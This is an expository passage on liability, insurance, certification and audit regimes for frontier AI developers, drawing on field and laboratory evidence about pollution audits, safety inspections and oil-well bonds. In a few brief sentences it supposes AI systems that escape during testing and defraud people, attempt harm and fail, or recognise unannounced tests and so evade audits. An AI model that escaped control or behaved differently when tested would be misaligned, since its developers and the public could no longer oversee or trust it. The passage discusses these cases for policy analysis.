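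Disclosure could still strengthen negligence suits. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards carry legal weight, because American courts can find a company negligent for failing to take a reasonable precaution that its whole industry neglects. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A court can similarly compare a developer's published safeguards with its conduct and with its rivals' practices. One remedy that van der Merwe and colleagues suggested was to make it harder for companies to avoid creating records, which compulsory reports also do.

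### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to letting courts set the standard of care when customers misuse a model. If a criminal defrauds thousands of people by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball thinks AI will become an equally basic technology, with too many misuses for its supplier to be liable for all of them. Courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, but it is hard to name an unforeseeable misuse of general intelligence.

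Ball also has practical complaints. Juries award very different sums for similar harms, and lawyers and administration take about half the money. Plaintiffs have a reason to sue the richest company involved, which will often be the model's developer even if another company was more careless. Judges and juries with no expertise might set the first real safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back in their competition with China.

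Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, for instance if the model escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

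Protection from lawsuits would weaken the incentive for effort that the certifier cannot measure. A full safe harbour does this in the split-effort example, and partial protection could too. If certification removed liability for more than a sixth of the risk of disaster, the unmeasured half of the effort would save the developer less than the $100 million a year it costs, and the developer would drop it. The exception for gross negligence would probably not prevent this, because it would be hard to call a developer grossly negligent if it met every published standard but neglected open-ended research. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection could also freeze safety practices at whatever the rules require while the field is still learning what works.

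Ball's best answer is that private certifiers would become better at measuring effort than a government agency. He expects competition among them to produce new methods, such as monitoring by AI agents. Developers would not need the threat of liability to make an effort that certifiers can measure. But certifiers might also compete by being lenient, which would attract careless developers. In the running example, a careless developer is four times as likely to cause a disaster, so protection from the resulting lawsuits is worth four times as much to it.

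To discourage leniency, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations. The threat would be less believable if most of the industry used the same certifier, because revoking its licence would remove protection from careful developers as well as careless ones.

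Ball would also consider limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. This would restore the incentive for hidden effort in the running example, where the disaster is 20,000 times that size. But it would still protect developers in many of the small misuse cases where Weil wants punitive damages.

### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect its customers, refuse the riskiest and require precautions from the rest. This works only if the customer could be held liable for the accident. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn, in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that without liability, insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs of their risks.

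Trout argues that the effect of an insurance requirement depends heavily on its design. If the law made many AI companies buy about $100 million of general cover, insurers would compete for customers and wait to learn from claims what to charge. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest developers would buy insurance from captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and would do little to restrain it.

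Trout instead favours a narrow requirement for a few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes that insurers normally exclude. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover and could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects few to offer much more than $500 million voluntarily. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers create a joint pool if the developers did not. Either way, there would probably be one specialised insurer, which could pay for safety research without competitors copying the results.

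The premium alone would give developers little reason to make more effort. In the running example, a fair price for $2 billion of cover against the disaster would be $400,000 a year under low effort and $100,000 under high effort. Saving $300,000 would not persuade a developer to spend $200 million on safety. For the smaller harm of $100 billion, with a yearly chance of 2 percent under low effort or 0.5 percent under high effort, the saving would be $30 million, which is still too little. Most of the insurer's effect would have to come from inspecting developers and refusing to cover those that took too few precautions.

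An insurer might also find cheaper ways to avoid paying claims. Under negligence, helping a customer win lawsuits can save an insurer as much money as preventing accidents. A single insurer for the whole industry might even prefer low safety standards, since courts compare a company's conduct with what its competitors do. For these reasons, Trout would combine the requirement with strict liability.

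*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government scheme whose fees would reflect the whole risk, which would give developers more to gain from taking care. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and score their answers in a way meant to reward honesty. Hidden effort would lower a developer's fee only if the experts could tell which developers were making it.

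### The nuclear precedent

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required American nuclear operators to buy insurance and has capped their liability. Before the Act, utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers were unwilling to provide it. The Act also directed claims to operators and provided government backing for larger losses. Insurers pooled their money to form a specialised company, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Under later amendments, if the damage from an accident exceeds one plant's insurance, the operators of other reactors must contribute.

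Trout sees this as evidence that a government can create an insurer where the market has failed to. Weil thinks it is the wrong model for AI because the cap relieves companies of the losses they should worry about most. Kierans and colleagues describe the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion. If AI developers had a similar cap at that amount, high effort in the running example would lower expected penalties by $1.5 million a year instead of $180 million.

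Trout replies that a high enough cap does little damage, because companies would not take much more care to avoid an even larger loss. In the running example, that would be true only of a cap above the $1.33 trillion threshold. With nuclear power, strict regulation can make up for the incentive that the cap removes, because engineers know how to make a reactor safe. Weil argues that no regulator could write equivalent rules for advanced AI. He also thinks that regulation almost entirely stifled American nuclear power, so he would not want to copy that regulation either.

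### Making rivals pay the excess

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a leading AI developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Friedman bases the proposal on the funds through which American insurance companies cover the obligations of a failed competitor. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI.

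Developers would then have a reason to monitor one another, and they understand the technology better than a regulator does. They might agree on common safety practices, share safety tools they would otherwise keep to themselves, or form a mutual insurer. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so they could do this openly.

Suppose the developer in the running example has four rivals, each also with $1.2 trillion. All five would lose everything in a $10 trillion disaster, so if the developer switched to high effort, each rival's expected losses would fall by $180 million a year, or $720 million in total. The developer needs only another $20 million to make the switch worthwhile, so its rivals could easily afford to pay it to take care if they could check that it had. But companies guard their research from competitors, and each rival would prefer to let the others pay for the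 monitoring. The formula would not reward hidden effort either, because a careful company can have as much computing power and revenue as a careless one.

A developer might take less care if its rivals were going to pay. Friedman's main safeguard is that the rivals would owe nothing until the responsible company had run out of money. If they instead started paying after the first $100 billion in the running example, the developer's own incentive to make high effort would fall from $180 million a year to $15 million. Friedman still considers exceptions, because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to an important safety breakthrough, or send its staff and technology to a less careful one. In such a case, the rivals' payments could be loans.

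Friedman also argues that the scheme would at least shift the burden of carelessness from the public to the industry, which would make rivals watch one another more closely. However, the scheme applies only after a court finds a developer liable, so it has the same problems with causation and proof as ordinary tort law.

### Disputed facts

Much of the disagreement is about how often warning shots would occur. Weil expects some from systems with narrow or short-term goals, which might cause harm even if they would be caught, and some from more ambitious systems that try something harmful and fail. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do serious harm without leaving a trace. Weil replied that he did not know how common warning shots would be, and that other policies would be necessary if developers could be confident of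 avoiding warning shots.

How often warning shots happen may matter less than whether the safety effort that prevents disasters also prevents warning shots. In the running example, the developer could afford a penalty large enough to induce high effort as long as high effort cut the yearly chance of a warning shot by at least 1 in 6,000. Penalties could therefore work even if warning shots were hundreds of times rarer than one every ten years, although courts would then have to award enormous sums for small accidents. If high effort did not make warning shots any rarer, no penalty for them would induce it, however common they were.

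The evidence on whether insurers would monitor AI developers is mixed. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier, and Trout reports that its ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings. In 1981, researchers calculated from premiums that nuclear insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of operation, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is good evidence that insurers can judge a rare risk, but it doesn't show that they made reactors safer, because the government also regulated the plants.

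The record of insurance against cyberattacks is less encouraging. According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff use it to show how hard it would be for insurers to price an individual AI company's risk. Trout answers that insurers can require precautions even when they cannot price them. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, from Tech Policy Press, partly credits nervous cyber insurers with the spread of multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. But an insurer can easily check whether a company uses it, and would have more difficulty checking whether safety researchers were pursuing the right questions.

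There is more agreement that developers know their own models best. Weil concludes that they should choose the precautions and pay for the results, while Ball wants specialised private bodies because he trusts neither juries nor a central agency to keep up. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts may struggle to find independent advice, since many leading experts have close ties to the companies. But a developer can know its model well and still misjudge the dangers, and Weil concedes that liability for catastrophic risk would not much worry a developer whose leaders dismiss that risk. He relies on insurers to correct this optimism, but Trout points out that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry, so an insurer might have to borrow engineers from the companies whose risks it is supposed to judge.

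## Controlled experiments on audits, inspections and liability

The best evidence on whether companies respond to audits and liability as the theory predicts comes from experiments that randomly assign subjects to different rules. None of these experiments involved an AI developer. The subjects were factories, ordinary workplaces and, in the laboratory, mostly students playing for a few euros or dollars.

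### Factory auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

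The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system, which differed from the old one in four ways. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these rechecks earned $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate earned $700.

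Near the end, the engineers rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. For soot and dust, auditors had reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent over it, so the auditors had caught at most about one violator in eight. In the running example, an auditor who caught one careless developer in eight, and never flagged a careful one, would raise the smallest sufficient fine from $333 million to $1.6 billion. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant, often placing them just below the limit.

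Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed system. This is strong evidence that the old system's incentives caused the false reporting, rather than incompetence or a few dishonest firms. It supports Brundage and colleagues' view that AI companies should not pay their auditors directly.

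The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. This result is less secure than the one about honesty, because the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if extreme readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

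Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which fits how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases. When pollution was less than 50 percent above the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. More truthful audit reports seem to have reduced pollution only where a severe penalty was likely to follow.

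### What might carry over to AI audits

The experiment does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant received all four. Testing each change separately would have taken many more plants. The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor chosen by the plant still benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks the readings, and an auditor paid a higher fee can still invent readings if nobody rechecks them.

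Paying auditors for accuracy began a year after the rest of the reform, which gives some weaker evidence on its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, though something else could have changed at the same time. A government that only created a central fund for AI auditors would be trying something that Duflo and colleagues did not test.

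The biggest difference from AI is that a second engineer can reliably check the auditors' measurements by sampling the same chimney with the same equipment. No equipment measures whether a developer's researchers follow up strange results. A second team could repeat an AI auditor's tests but might share the auditor's mistakes, and if it did, paying the auditor for accuracy would reward those mistakes.

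The plants knew when auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder on those days. Surprise rechecks help with this problem in factories, but they would help less with a model that can recognise a test even when it is unannounced.

Random assignment is also easier with dozens of audit firms, as in Gujarat, than with the few that could examine an advanced AI model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to learn a client's business, as they probably would with an AI developer.

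About 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for this. The reform did not significantly change that share. Under the old system, the plants that submitted no audit seem to have included some especially dirty ones. Voluntary AI audits would have the same problem.

Finally, the researchers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, so the results would not show whether some plants had cut those by releasing more of something else. This matters for AI because Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that a developer may neglect whatever its auditors do not measure.

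### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency inspects some workplaces at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. If both figures describe the same injuries, the average injury at inspected firms cost about 19 percent less, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular.

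Levine and his co-authors found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival, but small effects would be hard to detect with 818 workplaces. The injury data came from the compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*, so some of the decline could reflect fewer claims rather than fewer injuries. Inspections might just as well encourage workers to claim, however.

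The inspections reduced injuries even though employers already bore some of the cost of injuries through workers' compensation, which generally pays regardless of fault. This is some of the best evidence that checking conduct can reduce harm more than a penalty for harm does alone, as the theory of combined penalties predicts.

It is less clear why the inspections worked. An inspector can fine a firm, but can also point out a dangerous machine that the manager had overlooked. Information and encouragement can improve safety on their own. Brahm et al. (2026), in *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, ran a field experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms that encouraged managers and workers to cooperate on safety. The firms did more safety training and had fewer and less severe accidents, without any new penalty.

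AI auditors might help developers in the same way, by finding dangers that the developers missed. But a firm loses labour and pays compensation when its workers are injured, so it has its own reasons to act on advice about injuries. An AI developer's own reasons to act on advice about a catastrophe are much weaker.

### Liability in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely observe how much care a real company takes, but in a laboratory they can record every decision. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, had 180 students at the University of Jena in Germany decide whether to pay for safety. Each student had earned 40 units of money, worth about €6.70, by doing sums. In each round, a student could pay one unit to reduce the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. An accident wiped out the money of another student in the room. The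 students played two sets of five rounds, and any student who had an accident sat out the rest of that set.

The researchers tested three rules. With no liability, the injurer paid no compensation. Under strict liability, the injurer compensated the victim as far as their money allowed. Under negligence, the injurer owed this compensation only if they had not paid for safety in that round. The victim had 30 units to lose in half of the sessions, which the injurer could always repay, and 50 in the other half, which the injurer could never fully repay.

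| Rule | Care predicted for selfish players | Care when the injurer could pay in full | Care when the injurer could not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% | 70% |

Liability increased care, but by much less than the theory predicts. The difference between strict liability and negligence was small enough that it could be due to chance. Half of the decisions were careful even when carelessness cost the injurer nothing, probably because many students did not want to hurt someone else. Without liability, students who later described themselves as more selfish took less care than the others, but with liability they took about as much. Liability may therefore matter most for the least conscientious developers.

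Tiny incentives may explain much of the students' carelessness. Under strict liability, paying for safety raised a student's expected earnings by only 0.2 to 0.6 units a round, or 3 to 10 euro cents. A company with far more at stake would presumably calculate more carefully.

Injurers who could not pay in full took about as much care as the others, as the theory predicts. Under strict liability, the incentive threshold in this experiment was 25 units (1 divided by 0.04), and these injurers always had at least 35. They could not cover the victim's whole loss, but they had enough to lose to make safety worthwhile. The result therefore does not show that the judgment-proof problem is minor.

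The developer in the running example has only 90 percent of its threshold, which corresponds to a student with 22.5 units. Angelova and colleagues did not test that case. In theory, such a student would stop taking care under strict liability but not under negligence, where the threshold is 20 units.

Another laboratory experiment did find that insolvency reduces care. *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* (Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, 2021) studied pairs of firms that cause harm together and can spend money to make it less severe. Players who could not pay their share of the damages invested too little. The best way to divide liability depended on which firm was more solvent, as in Pommey's model of two partners.

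The evidence on strict liability and negligence is also mixed. In an earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), summarised by Angelova and colleagues, players under negligence took steady, nearly correct care for 35 rounds. Under strict liability, they took too much care at first and too little by the end. The experiment had no real victim, and players could choose from a range of care levels. Its results suggest that people may become careless as they gain experience, which Angelova and colleagues did not find over their ten rounds.

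### Frequent small penalties and rare large ones

A fine of $5 for every violation and a fine of $5,000 for one violation in a thousand cost an offender the same on average. Becker's argument for large, rare fines depends on people treating the two as equivalent. The psychologist Ido Erev and his colleagues have found that people often don't, and that whether they give the rare fine too much or too little weight depends on how they learn the odds.

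People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read a description of the odds. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* cites a classic study in which 80 percent of people preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. This suggests that rare, severe fines should deter people well.

The pattern reverses with experience. In a later experiment, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 shekel for certain and taking a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. About half took the certain loss at first, but after seeing the results of five rounds, 65 percent took the gamble.

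Erev's explanation is that people rely on small samples of their past experience. If an event happens with probability p, a sample of k past rounds doesn't include it with probability (1 − p)^k. For a loss with a 1 in 20 chance per round, that probability is more than half when k is 13 or less. Someone who thinks back over ten rounds will therefore usually recall no loss, and will choose as if losses do not happen.

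After a rare loss, people are least likely to choose the option that would have avoided it about three rounds later, and most likely to do so 11 to 16 rounds later. Forgetting does not fully explain this pattern, because it would make people most cautious just after the loss and gradually less so. Erev's explanation is that people look for past situations that resemble the present one. Few situations resemble the aftermath of a rare loss, so people again rely on a small sample.

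By the same formula, a careless developer in the running example would need about 3,500 years of experience before it was more likely than not to have had a disaster. With the rigorous auditor, which flags 70 percent of careless developers, it would probably pay a fine in the first year. If the regulator audited it in a random third of years, it would probably pay a fine within three years.

In *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010) tested frequent punishment directly. Eighty students played in groups of four for 200 rounds, choosing between two unmarked buttons. One button always gave 1 point. The other broke an unstated rule and earned the player 3 points, or nothing if the player was punished. In half of the groups, the computer punished one violator per round. In the other half, it punished every violation until it had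 given 200 punishments.

With one punishment per round, players broke the rule 67 percent of the time. When the computer punished every early violation, they broke it 8 percent of the time. The stricter policy also used fewer punishments, an average of 56 per group compared with more than 190, because players soon stopped breaking the rule.

This experiment does not cleanly test how people weigh rare events, because breaking the rule sometimes earned more points than obeying it. If all four players in a group broke it, each had only a one in four chance of punishment and earned 2.25 points on average, compared with 1 point for obeying. Later experiments with 816 students and online participants compared frequent inspections and small fines with rare inspections and large fines, keeping the expected fine equal. Frequent inspections still reduced violations more, even when the experimenters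 announced the size of the fine in advance. The advantage disappeared when the less frequent inspections were moderately likely rather than rare.

Erev and colleagues also tried gentle enforcement in real exams. Seven university courses each held their exam in two rooms. In one room, the supervisors drew up a seating plan at the start, as usual. In the other, they waited 50 minutes, which left them free to give warnings early. In all seven courses, students in the second room reported less cheating. This result depends on students' impressions, since nobody counted the actual cheating.

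Frequent punishment requires frequent detection. In the researchers' simulations, punishing every early violation lost most of its advantage when the chance of detecting a violation fell below about 30 percent, even though they raised the fine to compensate. That figure depends on the details of the simulation, but the same problem may arise with auditors like the compliant one in the earlier example, which flags only 20 percent of careless developers.

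### Companies with lawyers and risk officers

A large company's lawyers can read the penalties in a statute, and its risk officers can estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened, so the company doesn't have to rely on memory. In such decisions from description, people tend to give rare events too much weight. A board that reads a report on catastrophic liability might therefore be more cautious than the expected penalty warrants.

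This expertise may not solve the problem. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, a paper on the psychology of risk, describes how people can overestimate the probability of a rare event when asked about it but still act as if it won't happen. A risk officer's estimate could therefore be accurate, or even too high, without much effect on what the company does. Announcing the fines in the laboratory also did not make people treat rare, severe penalties like frequent ones.

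Different decisions in the same company may also depend on different kinds of information. Executives may consult lawyers before releasing a major model. An engineer deciding whether to investigate an odd test result probably relies on experience, and odd results have never led to a disaster in that experience. If so, the threat of liability would affect releases more than everyday diligence, which is also harder for auditors to see than any other safety effort.

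Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people violate rules less after being penalised. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed-camera records for more than a million cars. After drivers received a speeding ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and repeat offences fell by 70 percent. A higher fine had only a limited additional effect. The study examined real fines, but it was not a randomised experiment and it covered individual drivers rather than companies.

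In California, injuries fell at real firms after random inspections. If those firms had already worked out the expected cost of breaking safety rules, an inspection should have taught them little about enforcement, but they may have learned that inspectors do come, or discovered hazards in their own buildings. In Gujarat, plants responded to the penalties the regulator actually used rather than the harsher ones it could have used. Either experience or good legal advice could explain that response.

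These results make frequent, modest penalties a sensible addition to the threat of liability for AI developers, but they do not show how a large technology company would behave. Even the basic psychology is unsettled. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) accept that there is some gap between description and experience but consider its causes and exact nature unclear.

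In *Big Data without Big Brothers*, Erev, Hreib and Teodorescu (2024) give another argument for frequent penalties. They believe that most serious violations start with smaller ones that an authority could catch early. That may be true of a developer that gradually stops reviewing its safety logs, but catching small violations early would not help with a disaster that arises from a danger nobody had thought to check for.

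### Small stakes and frequent accidents

The students in Jena could lose less than €7, and those in Erev's button experiment played for a bonus of $2 to $7. The students could only choose whether to take care, whereas a company can also move money into a subsidiary, hide evidence, lobby for a weaker rule or spend years fighting a claim in court. Higher stakes might make companies more careful than the students, but they would also make these alternatives more attractive.

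The field experiments had higher stakes but covered only ordinary harms. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade if the engineers who did the rechecks colluded with the auditors. An AI regulator would need its auditors to stay honest for decades, even if no disaster exposed their mistakes.

Accidents also have to be fairly common for an experiment to work. The students in Jena made about 1,550 decisions. If the chance of an accident had been 1 in 5,000, as it is for a careless developer in the running example, there would probably have been no accidents. Experimenters therefore use much higher probabilities, but people may respond differently to accidents so rare that they never see one.

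A larger field experiment would not solve this. Suppose a regulator could find 818 developers like the one in the running example, matching the number of workplaces in the California study, and induce half of them to make high effort. The chance of no disaster in either group would be 90 percent in the first year and 36 percent over ten years. Any disaster would cost $10 trillion.

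## Statistical studies of firms whose liability changed

Legislatures and courts sometimes change how much a company can lose if it causes harm. When a change affects only some companies, researchers can compare them with the rest, much as in an experiment, but with real companies risking their own money.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a 2001 Texas law that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Its online appendix gives a simple example of the method using blowouts, accidents in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well. After the law passed, blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 66 percent in Texas and slightly in neighbouring Louisiana, where the law did not apply. Subtracting Louisiana's change from Texas's leaves a drop of 51 percent.

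That figure measures the effect of the law only if Texas would have changed as Louisiana did had the law not passed. It would be wrong if something else made Texas drilling safer in the same years, or if the law drove careless Texas drillers into Louisiana. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the law, but they can check whether the two groups had similar trends before it, and whether companies that the law should not have affected changed anyway.

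### Bonds for oil and gas producers in Texas

When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that oil and salt water do not leak into groundwater. This costs thousands of dollars. A small producer could instead close the company and leave an "orphan well" for the state to plug.

Fines did little to stop this. Boomhower's thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), which contains an earlier version of the study, cites a review of Texas's penalties for breaking oil and gas rules. The state had collected only a third of the money, and the fines that went unpaid were usually owed by companies that had gone out of business with no assets. These were penalties for conduct, so action-based penalties can also fail when a company is too poor to pay them.

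The 2001 law required every producer to post a bond. Nearly all bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the producer left pollution or unplugged wells behind. The sum was $2 per foot of well, or about $6,600 for a well of average depth, although a producer could cover up to ten wells with a single $25,000 bond. Before the law, producers with a good record could pay $100 a year instead, and most did.

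Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, during the 12 months from March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months long before, so producers could not choose when the rule would apply to them. About 10 percent of producers had been leaving the industry each year. That rate rose to about 16 percent as soon as the bonds became compulsory, and fell back once every producer's renewal month had passed. The estimated increase, using Louisiana as the comparison, is 7.5 percentage points.

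| Size of producer | Left in the year before bonds | Left in the year bonds arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Among producers that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut output by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Licence renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect on output. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

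Departing companies together went from abandoning about 16 wells a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25 percent across the industry and 33 percent among the smallest four-fifths of producers. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), reports no meaningful change among large drillers.

The evidence is strongest for departures, because they rose and fell exactly when the bonds took effect. The drop in orphan wells is also convincing, since it began with the first companies to leave after the bonds were in place, and a comparison with Louisiana gives a similar estimate. The drop in violations is less certain. Boomhower dates it from June 2001, when the law passed, reasoning that producers were already trying to earn lower premiums. That is plausible, but Boomhower concedes that the numbers could also reflect a gradual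 decline already under way.

The drop in blowouts looks too large for the law to explain all of it. According to the thesis, the smallest producers, which together pumped a fifth of the state's oil and gas, accounted for only about 40 percent of blowouts before the change. Even if they had all stopped having blowouts, the total would have fallen by about 40 percent, not by 51 or 66. Large producers may have become safer for some other reason.

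### Why the small producers reacted

A bond changed little for a producer that could afford to plug its wells and clean up its spills, because it already expected to pay for them. Most Texas producers could not afford those costs. Four-fifths of the state's producers earned less than about $1 million a year, and a fifth earned less than $27,000.

Insurers also charged according to risk. A safe producer with five wells might pay $330 a year for its bond, while one with weak finances or a bad record might pay $2,475 and have to put up collateral. A company with $27,000 in revenue would spend about 9 percent of it on the higher premium.

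In the thesis, the companies that left had 42 percent more rule violations per well than those that stayed. For 22 percent of the companies that left, plugging all their wells would have cost more than twice their annual revenue, compared with 9.5 percent of those that stayed. Some small producers complained that the rule punished them for being small, and the cost of arranging a bond probably drove out a few that were careful but poor, which is Shavell's objection to asset requirements.

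The thesis estimates that violations per well fell by 19 percent overall and by 16 percent among producers that were in business throughout, so the departure of bad producers does not explain most of the improvement. Insurers seem to have persuaded many of the remaining producers to take more care, as the theory predicts when an insurer can observe how a company behaves. A Texas insurer could look up a producer's violations and see how many idle wells it had, whereas an insurer of AI developers would have much less information about their behavior.

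### Parent companies and toxic waste

The Texas law increased companies' exposure to the cost of harm. The US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* reduced that exposure for some parent companies.

Under a 1980 federal law, often called Superfund, the government can make the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. Cleaning up a high-priority site costs $43 million on average, which may be more than the subsidiary that polluted it is worth. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent company had to pay the rest. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or could have. In others, it was liable only if it had abused the legal separation between the two companies, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, leaving a parent liable only if it had abused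 that separation or had operated the polluting facility itself.

Parent companies in the first group of regions therefore gained protection, while little changed for those in the second. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, including plants with the same parent. In the five years after the ruling, releases of toxic chemicals into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the other plants. Before the ruling, the two groups had followed similar trends.

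Several further results suggest that the ruling caused the increase. Plants without a parent company did not increase their releases, although they faced the same local economy. Releases into air or water, which Superfund clean-ups rarely involve, did not clearly change. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, which were the most likely to leave a parent with clean-up costs.

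Akey and Appel also examined why pollution rose. The plants became about 15 to 17 percent less likely to improve their production processes in ways that reduce waste, such as by upgrading equipment. Cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, continued as before. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The parents seem to have saved money on precautions that required investment, as expected under moral hazard.

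The size of the increase in releases is uncertain. About 88 percent of the records show no ground releases, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. Their estimate of 5 to 9 percent is the change in this logged measure as a share of its average, not a percentage increase in pounds. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that this common method can give misleading answers. They re-estimated results from six published papers, including Akey and Appel's, with a method that handles zeros better. The estimates changed markedly in all six and switched direction in three. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, found similar problems in a set of 46 papers.

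The finding about production processes does not have this weakness, because it depends only on whether a plant made an improvement. It is therefore better evidence than the headline figure is that protecting parent companies from liability reduced their subsidiaries' safety effort.

Throughout this period, another federal law regulated how working plants handled and disposed of waste. Precautions still declined, which fits the theory that liability can motivate some effort that regulation misses.

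### Hazards that move to companies that cannot pay

Companies may respond to liability by getting rid of dangerous work instead of making it safer. In an early study, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that this happened in the United States in the 1970s. According to Boomhower's thesis, courts were becoming stricter about harms that take years to appear, such as those from workers' exposure to carcinogens. Over the same period, the number of small firms in dangerous industries grew. A large company could avoid the risk of a ruinous claim by leaving the hazardous step to a small firm that would have little to lose when the illnesses appeared.

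This pattern is suggestive, but the study compared different industries instead of following companies before and after a clear change in the law. Small firms might have entered dangerous industries for other reasons, such as new technology or changing demand.

In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked sales of oil and gas wells between companies. Wells that earned little were especially likely to be sold, and to end up with companies that had lower revenue. After a sale, wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged. The data cover four states, including Texas, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). The bonds Texas required from 2001 may have moved wells towards safer companies for a time without removing the incentive to sell the worst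 ones to companies that could not afford to plug them.

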